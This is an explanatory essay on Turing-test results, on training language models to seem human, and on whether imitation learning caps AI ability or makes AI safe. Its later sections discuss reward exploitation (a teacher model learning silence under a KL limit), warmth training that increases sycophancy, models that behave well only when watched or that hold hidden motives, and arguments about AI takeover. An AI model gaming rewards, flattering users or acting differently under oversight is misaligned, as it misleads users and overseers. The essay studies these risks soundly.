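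Interrogators may not have tried very hard, since they had no reward for a correct verdict. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that rewards, or practice with feedback, might improve accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tried feedback in their tests with fixed responses, but it brought no statistically significant improvement.

One objection is that the researchers chose the persona. They tried five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study and picked the ones that worked best. A shy young person who writes in slang can also give short answers without arousing suspicion, much as the chatbot Eugene Goostman could by posing as a schoolboy.

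Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that ELIZA also followed rules that a person wrote. They add that a model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI, and that developers could train the persona into a model instead of prompting for it. These replies seem right, at least as a defence of the claim that the models passed.

They also argue that superficial tricks can't explain a pass, because the machine must seem more human than half of the people it competes with. This does not quite follow, since casual writing alone was enough for a score of 70% in the example above. In practice, such tricks are limited because interrogators also notice whether the answers make sense.

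### Other languages, voices and people

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model also passed a three-party test in Finnish. The test may be harder to pass in speech. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that listen and talk, and human judges judged correctly about 73% of the time. Speech gives judges more evidence than text does, including tone and timing, so a model whose writing seems human could still be identified by its voice.

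Imitating a particular person to people who know them should be harder still. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate one member of their team, using ten years of that author's personal messages. When the system and a friend both pretended to be the author, interrogators who knew the author picked the system as the real one in 7 of 10 rounds. When the system competed with the real author, the interrogators picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds.

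Neither result differs significantly from chance, but the second is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The rules also helped impersonators. Everyone had to discuss an assigned problem, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and interrogators could not ask about shared memories, as a friend normally would.

### How much ability a pass requires

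ELIZA's results show that passing this test takes some ability. It lost most of its games in both groups and scored lowest in the longest conversations. Some interrogators who chose it as the human thought an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic. Its failures could therefore look human, as PARRY's did, but not often enough for it to pass. Interrogators typically had time to ask each witness about four questions in the short games and about eleven in the long ones, and a program has to answer most of these sensibly to pass.

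General ability is not enough either, since GPT-4.5 without a persona did not score significantly better than ELIZA. Passing seems to require both basic conversational skill and the right manner. The experiments don't show how much skill is needed, because none of them tested a small language model with the same persona prompt.

LLaMa-3.1-405B, which passed the Turing test, dates from 2024 and is clearly much less capable than the best models of 2026. Even the leading models of March 2026 failed nearly all of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, so LLaMa almost certainly could not have solved them. Passing as human in a 15-minute conversation with an ordinary judge therefore does not require the kind of ability that those puzzles test.

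More searching judges might demand more. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, had nine language models imitate and judge one another. Suppose that model B talks to a partner that is equally likely to be another copy of B or model A imitating B. A passes if

probability that B identifies its partner correctly ≤ 1/2 + ε,

where ε is a small allowance above guessing. The researchers combined the results of such games into a score for each model, and the scores ranked the models much as standard tests of ability do. The models acting as judges asked science and logic questions more often than people do in Turing tests.

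This supports Dennett's view that an interrogator who asks probing questions can turn imitation into a test of ability. But whether imitation tests ability depends as much on the target as on the questions, because a system has to solve the problems a strong model can solve in order to imitate that model, but has to fail at many of them to imitate an ordinary person.

Even among machines, imitation depends on more than ability. Mitropolsky and colleagues describe an imaginary agent that asks its partner for a password known only to its copies. A far more capable agent would fail this test unless it had already met a copy and learned the password. French meant his questions about breakfast cereals and teddy bears to expose machines in roughly this way.

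Zhang and colleagues found little relation between how well systems imitate people and how accurate they are by ordinary measures, but they compared the two only for image-captioning systems. GIT's captions scored higher than BLIP's, but judges found BLIP's harder to tell from human ones. In another experiment, the researchers asked people to imitate a machine's answers, and judges still identified every one as human, as Turing would have expected. Failing to imitate a machine does not show that these people lacked ability.

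### Training models to seem human

A persona prompt changes a model's manner temporarily, but training can change it permanently and might also damage the model's abilities. Three experiments trained models to be more human-like in some respect and measured what else changed.

Hasan and colleagues used the Turing test transcripts as a source of rewards:

1. They reduced their 32 traits to the 16 that best separated people from machines, and gave each a weight. Brief, casual replies had the largest positive weight, followed by small typing errors and informal grammar.
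2. Several language models wrote conversations between a doctor and an imaginary patient. GPT-5 rated the patient's replies on each trait, and the weighted total gave each conversation a score.
3. The researchers trained seven models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, to prefer the higher-scoring conversation in each of 7,175 pairs.

They then asked 69 people to play the doctor, talk to two chatbots at a time and say which seemed more human. One of the trained models, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 62%, compared with 54% for its original version and 34% for GPT-4o-mini. Training Qwen brought a modest improvement of about 37 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of 55% in a direct comparison with the original. The chatbots competed only with each other, so the study doesn't show that any of them could pass for a person.

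*HAL* reports that the training did not affect the models' overall performance, but Hasan and colleagues tested only emotional intelligence. On one of the two tests, the three smallest models gained 4 to 13 points, while the four larger ones lost 0.3 to 2.4. The researchers acknowledge that other abilities might have changed. A habit of giving short, casual answers might do no harm in a chat but could make a model worse at problems that need several steps of written reasoning.

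In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) trained five small models to express feelings, intentions and self-awareness. They asked the models questions such as "Do you want to continue existing?" and rewarded answers that the original version of the same model rated as more human-like. They trained a second set with the rewards reversed, which produced cold, mechanical answers.

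The differences between the two sets were mostly small. All five human-like models scored 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points lower on a test of truthfulness. But they were slightly better at answering correctly in a test where users often suggested a wrong answer. On questions about social bias, they did worse when the text did not contain enough information to answer, and slightly better when it did.

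These results compare two trained models with each other, not with the original model. If the human-like version is less truthful than the mechanical one, the human-like training may have reduced truthfulness, or the mechanical training may have reduced it less. Ishikawa and colleagues chose this design because extra training usually lowers performance whatever it teaches, and they wanted to separate that effect from the effect of being human-like.

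The trained models still said they were AIs when asked whether they were human, so they would have failed immediately in the 19% of Jones and Bergen's games where the interrogator asked this. Expressing feelings as a person might is a different kind of human-likeness from being mistaken for a person.

Training for warmth had a much clearer drawback. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote replies from real chatbot conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content the same, and trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the results. The models' error rates on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points.

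The gap between the warm and original models was largest, at 11.9 points, when users said they were sad. Warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Training two of the models to be cold using the same method did little or no harm, so the cause was probably warmth rather than extra training in general.

The models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, apart from one drop in the smallest model, so they had not simply become less able. They seem to have kept the relevant knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation, perhaps because the training examples taught them to put the user's feelings first. People also soften unwelcome truths to protect a relationship, so the change may have made the models more human-like in an unhelpful way.

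However, warmth is only one part of human-likeness and may not help a model pass for a person. When Hasan and colleagues asked participants how they had recognised the less human chatbot, 17 of 55 mentioned overly polite or formal replies. Impatience, shown by ending the chat quickly, was one trait that counted in favour of a witness being human. A model trained to be always sympathetic could therefore become less accurate and easier to identify as a machine.

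## Whether a system trained to imitate people is limited to human ability

Training language models to be warmer made them less reliable, but they kept most of what they had learned by imitating human writing. Since about 2015, researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued over whether imitation limits a system to human ability. If it does, imitation may be a safe way to build AI, but it can't produce systems much more capable than people.

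### Why imitation looked safe

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a "copycat" that predicts what you would do in a situation and then does it. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". If you wouldn't scheme to take over the world, your copycat won't either, so nobody has to foresee and forbid every possible scheme.

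Imitation was also a realistic proposal, because many ordinary systems already learned this way. Christiano pointed out in *How common is imitation?* (2016) that object recognition systems copy the people who label pictures and translation systems copy human translators, although engineers don't usually describe this as imitation.

A system that imitates a person seems limited to what that person can do, so Christiano proposes having it imitate a person who already has help from AI. For example, if one system can carry out a robot's basic movements, a person can instruct it to do jobs that would be too hard if they had to control every joint. A second system can then learn by imitating the person and the first system together. Repeating this might raise the limit well above what an unaided person can do, although each new system could also copy the previous one's mistakes.

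### An imitator that can't copy exactly

Christiano's main objection is that machines and people have different abilities, so most systems won't be able to copy people exactly. He gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does.

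Suppose we train the robot to be as hard as possible to tell from the person. A judge watches one attempt by each, without knowing which is which:

| Robot's behaviour | Does the same as the person | Judge identifies the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Always stacks the blocks slowly | 0% | 100% |
| Always knocks them over | 5% | 97.5% |

If the robot stacks slowly and succeeds, the judge can always identify it, because the person never does that. If the robot always fails, the judge has to guess in the 5% of cases where the person fails too, and half of those guesses will be right. The best imitation is therefore a robot that never succeeds, even though the user wants one that stacks slowly and succeeds.

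Early chatbot programmers had a similar incentive, because they could easily make a chatbot imitate human typing errors but could not give it a person's knowledge.

One way round the problem is to compare only the finished piles. The slow robot would then match the person 95% of the time. But someone has to decide which features of behaviour count. In all other respects the robot may do things the person never would, so the simple guarantee that made the copycat attractive no longer holds.

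In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests that the person could instead do the task in a way that is easy to copy. He describes a game between Hugh, who is human, Arthur, the AI system in training, and Eva, another AI system that acts as judge:

1. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task.
2. Eva guesses which attempt is whose.
3. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh tries to pass for Arthur, but he must always complete the task.

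In the block-stacking example, Hugh, the human, would learn to stack slowly because Arthur, the AI, can do that too. If Arthur knocked the pile over, Eva, the judge, would identify Arthur immediately, because Hugh never knocks it over. Arthur therefore learns to stack the blocks successfully, although nobody rewards Arthur for success itself.

Arthur can learn from the game only what lies in the "intersection" of his abilities and Hugh's, which may be much less than either can do alone. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can cross a room, but neither can copy how the other does it. Christiano would again rely on AI assistants to get beyond this limit, but he is less certain that they would work here.

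### Predicting people can be harder than being one

Language models brought the question back in a different form, because they learn by predicting text that people wrote. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting what people write can demand more ability than any of the writers had, so such a model is not necessarily limited to their level.

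One of his examples is a list of products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. To write the entry "8633, 89, 97", a person only had to choose 89 and 97 and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right reaches the product first, and has to factorise it to predict the rest. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how to do this in a reasonable time.

Less artificial text can also be harder to predict than to write. The methods section of a scientific paper comes before the results, so a model predicting the results has to predict how the experiment turned out. The scientists didn't need to do that, because they ran the experiment. A poet may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict one word at a time, with only a fixed amount of computation for each word.

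Predicting a mistake is harder than making it. The witness in Turing's paper only had to forget to carry a 1 to get a sum wrong. To predict that wrong answer, a model would have to work out both the correct total and the slip this witness was likely to make. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who plays you, including your errors, without being as error-prone as you are.

He concludes that the task language models train on is harder than being human, and that it would be surprising if they solved it by thinking the way people do.

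### What training achieves

Yudkowsky's examples show what perfect prediction would require, but training doesn't produce perfect predictors. He says himself that GPT won't learn to factorise large numbers. Learning to do so would also improve a model's training score very little. If ten words in every million were prime factors, and a model gave each a probability of 1 in 1,000, learning to factorise would raise its average log-likelihood by about 0.00007 per word. Making every correct word 1% more probable would raise it by about 0.01, over 140 times as much.

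Critics in the discussion below the post object that the task of being a human isn't capped at human ability either, since a more intelligent person would do it better. For example, nobody perfectly predicts the signals from their own eyes, so doing the task perfectly would take more than human ability. Comparing the best possible score on a task with what people achieve is little help in predicting how well a particular system will do.

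One defender accepts that the same is true of practically all tasks, including chess and calculating the digits of pi. The defenders read the post as claiming only that training on text keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. I think this claim is correct, and it is enough to show that human data don't automatically limit a model to human ability. Large language models already predict rare words too accurately to match the expectations of human readers.

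However, a superhuman predictor won't always give superhuman answers. A perfect predictor given the number 8633 in the format of the list would supply the factors, because correct factors come next in that kind of text. But if asked how long a colony of bats takes to fill half a cave, it would be wrong as often as the people it had learned from. It can answer better than people only where the text contains something that people could not have worked out from the preceding words.

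### Playing better than the players

In chess, people choose their moves from the same information that an imitator gets, so there is no equivalent of the prime numbers. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that an imitator can still play better than everyone it learned from.

Researchers trained three fairly small language models on Lichess games, using only games between players rated up to 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for the third. The models learned to predict the text of a game and were never given a board or the rules. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish at three levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

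The result depended on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses its more probable moves. At temperature T, the usual method replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 0.001, the model makes its most probable move almost every time.

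At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on games by players rated up to 1000 played at about 1450, and the one trained on games by players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. Under the Elo formula, the first model's lead of about 450 points gives it an expected score of about 93% against the best players in its training data. At a temperature of 1, neither model played better than the best players in its training data.

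Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator sampling at temperature 1 can't outperform the best player it learned from, provided that every player contributes equally in every position. Sampling this way is equivalent to picking a player at random and making that player's move. The imitator's win rate is therefore the average of the players' win rates, which can't be higher than the best player's. For example, if three players would win 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, the imitator wins 50%.

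A low temperature can do better because it works like a vote. Suppose three advisers are each right 60% of the time about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

If three advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 11 advisers the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 about 98%. A model trained on millions of games combines far more judgments than this.

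When there are many options, the right one doesn't need a majority to be the most common choice. If 40% of players find the best move and the rest split evenly among six mistakes, each mistake is chosen by 10%. The most common move is then right every time, although most players are wrong.

Players can also make up for gaps in each other's knowledge. One player might be perfect in openings but pick moves at random in endings, while another does the reverse. In an ending with 20 legal moves, one of them best, the average of their probabilities is 52.5% for the best move and 2.5% for each of the others. In openings the players' roles are switched, and the best move is again the most probable. A model that learns these averages and always makes the most probable move will therefore be perfect in both.

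In the chess experiment, most of the benefit of lowering the temperature came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering it from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average. In some positions the gain exceeded 5 points, presumably because many players would have found a good move but some would have blundered.

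### When the vote fails

The calculation for three advisers changes if they make the same mistakes, are usually wrong, or differ greatly in ability.

| Three advisers | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Each right 60% of the time, independently | 64.8% |
| Each right 60% of the time, always in agreement | 60% |
| Each right 40% of the time, independently | 35.2% |
| Right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, independently | 79.2% |

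In the last row, the vote is better than the two weaker advisers but worse than the best one. Likewise, a system that imitates a large crowd may perform worse than the crowd's best member. Zhang and colleagues capped the players' ratings, so no player in the data was far stronger than the rest of the top group.

Shared errors are a more serious problem. On reasoning problems like the one about the bats, the most common answer people give is intuitive but wrong. If this were true of every problem, a model that always gave the most common human answer would never be right, while a model that gave each answer as often as people do would be right as often as they are. A low temperature removes mistakes that vary from person to person but makes shared mistakes more frequent.

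The third chess model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. The researchers attribute this to the lower variety in stronger players' moves, which leaves fewer individual errors for a vote to cancel out. They found that variety fell from the first dataset to the third, but they could measure it only in positions that occur often, mainly openings and endings. Another possibility is that a small model playing without a board can't get far beyond 1500, whatever games it learns from.

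A vote also can't produce a move that nobody proposes, and it will reject a move that few people propose. A vote among people would almost certainly have rejected AlphaGo's move 37. Zhang and colleagues describe their effect as "just denoising of errors" and say that it is not evidence of novel reasoning. A system trained to imitate people can therefore outperform every individual in its data, but this method only selects among things that people already do.

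### Rewarding results instead

Reinforcement learning can reward an answer that few people would give. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, argues that making models copy human reasoning limits them to the quality of the human examples. The chess results show that this limit isn't strict. DeepSeek's other reason to avoid copying is that people's written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that helped produce them, so a model that copies the solutions won't learn those steps.

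DeepSeek therefore trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, without showing it any worked solutions. For each question, the method works roughly as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers, each with its reasoning.
2. A program rewards correct final answers and the required layout. It doesn't assess the reasoning.
3. Each answer gets a score equal to its reward minus the average for the group, divided by the group's standard deviation.
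4. Training makes answers with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable.

If all 16 answers have the right layout and 4 are correct, each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. These scores don't depend on how a person would have solved the problem. The researchers penalized the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself, but the penalty was very small, and every 400 steps they replaced that version with the current one. The pull towards human writing could therefore weaken throughout training.

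The model's accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Its answers became longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common, so some of the new behaviour looked quite human. Imitation had supplied much of the ability that reinforcement learning improved. DeepSeek notes that the base model, trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, could already suggest plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning selected the ones that worked.

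Other behaviour became harder for people to follow. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning. When developing its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a separate study, reports that DeepSeek-R1's first training examples included reasoning by DeepSeek-R1-Zero that human annotators had corrected.

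DeepSeek tested the language reward on a smaller model. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more as training continued. The reward kept the language consistent, left performance in mathematics about the same, and slightly reduced performance in coding.

This is weak evidence that mixing languages helps a model reason. Performance fell in only one of two subjects, and any extra reward can make training focus less on correct answers. DeepSeek suggests a simpler explanation for the mixing, which is that the base model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text. Bilingual people mix languages too, so the habit isn't clearly inhuman. The experiment does show that rewarding only correct answers did not keep the model writing in one language, as most people do.

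The full model's accuracy on the AIME problems fell to 59.0% after training on a small set of readable, human-like examples, but further reinforcement learning raised it to 79.8%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. On a Chinese mathematics contest, the final model scored 78.8%, compared with 88.1% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two models differ in too many ways for these scores to isolate the effect of readable reasoning on accuracy.

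Reinforcement learning on results rewards a model for good results whether or not its behaviour is human-like, so human habits can disappear where they hurt results but otherwise survive. This is consistent with other researchers' finding that models matched people's choices slightly less well, on average, after training in step-by-step reasoning.

### Staying close to an imitator

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that, in theory, a penalty for leaving the base model reweights human probabilities in the same way as KL-regularised search. But a larger penalty may not give us both high ability and human-like behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system can stay close to an imitator of people while behaving quite unlike people.

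In one experiment, a language model played a teacher talking to a student, and another program rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers limited the total KL divergence between the teacher's behaviour and the base model's over the whole conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then often said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward.

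The limit allowed this because only the first few empty messages add much KL divergence. Suppose the base model assigns a probability of 1% to a first empty message, 10% to a second, 50% to a third and 95% to each one after that. The first three add 4.6, 2.3 and 0.7 units, and the next twenty together add only about 1. The total is about 8.6, which is below 10, the stricter of the experiment's two limits.

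A limit of 10 roughly means the base model must give the behaviour a probability of at least 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think fewer than 1 in 22,000 real conversations have a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The base model overestimated how likely this behaviour was, and reinforcement learning exploited the error.

The researchers argue that this is a general problem. A careful imitator in an unfamiliar situation can't rule out simple behaviour that people would never choose, so it gives that behaviour some probability. They propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its plausible models of people, and asks a person for help when those models disagree. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for large language models. The researchers acknowledge that ruling out radically inhuman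 behaviour could limit how far a system exceeds human ability.

### Whether human-likeness makes a system safer

The best argument for human-likeness is that we know roughly what people do. *When can a mimic surprise you?* argues that someone with only a crude idea of the training data can often forecast what a good mimic will do. These forecasts become unreliable when the mimic's makers tune it to control something it normally couldn't fully control, as the silent teacher learned to control the student's mood. People can also check reasoning in one ordinary language more easily than reasoning in a mixture of two.

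Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced system trained only to imitate people is very unlikely to take control of humanity and let it die out. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A system that did this would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person and easy to distinguish from one.

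This is a good argument about a nearly perfect imitator, but the robot with the blocks shows that an imperfect one can fail in ways the people it imitates don't. The argument also concerns only extinction. Even an excellent imitator could reproduce ordinary human faults such as dishonesty, cruelty or carelessness.

The forum discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* raises the concern that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that imitations of them wouldn't be either. An AI system could easily be in such circumstances. A million fast copies of one person, working together, would have more power than almost anyone has had, and that person's everyday behaviour would be a poor guide to how the copies would use it.

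Similar behaviour doesn't show similar motives either. Two employees may both be honest while the manager is watching, one because she values honesty and the other because she fears being caught. Only the second will steal when the manager leaves. A language model could also be like Yudkowsky's actress, who can play a kind person without being kind. A character in the dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* finds the comparison unconvincing as an argument against making AI safe by imitating people. I agree that it doesn't show that a model has hidden motives, only that human-like output can't rule them out.

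There is also a more specific argument that an imitator would develop dangerous goals, which Cohen and Hutter trace to Yudkowsky. To predict people very well, a system may need a part that decides what to pay attention to. That part's goal would be accurate prediction, and it might try to take over the world to get more resources for it.

They reply that the part's choices have only ever affected a calculation inside a computer, and that the calculation ends when the prediction is made. The simplest theory that fits this experience is that its choices affect nothing else. The part would therefore have no reason to think it could influence the outside world, even if it knew a lot about it.

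I find this reply fairly convincing for a system that only predicts. It is less reassuring for one that learns from the results of its actions, because that system has evidence that its choices affect more than a calculation. Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitation and say that other kinds of AI are a reason for concern. Most current assistants and reasoning models have also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the argument doesn't cover them.
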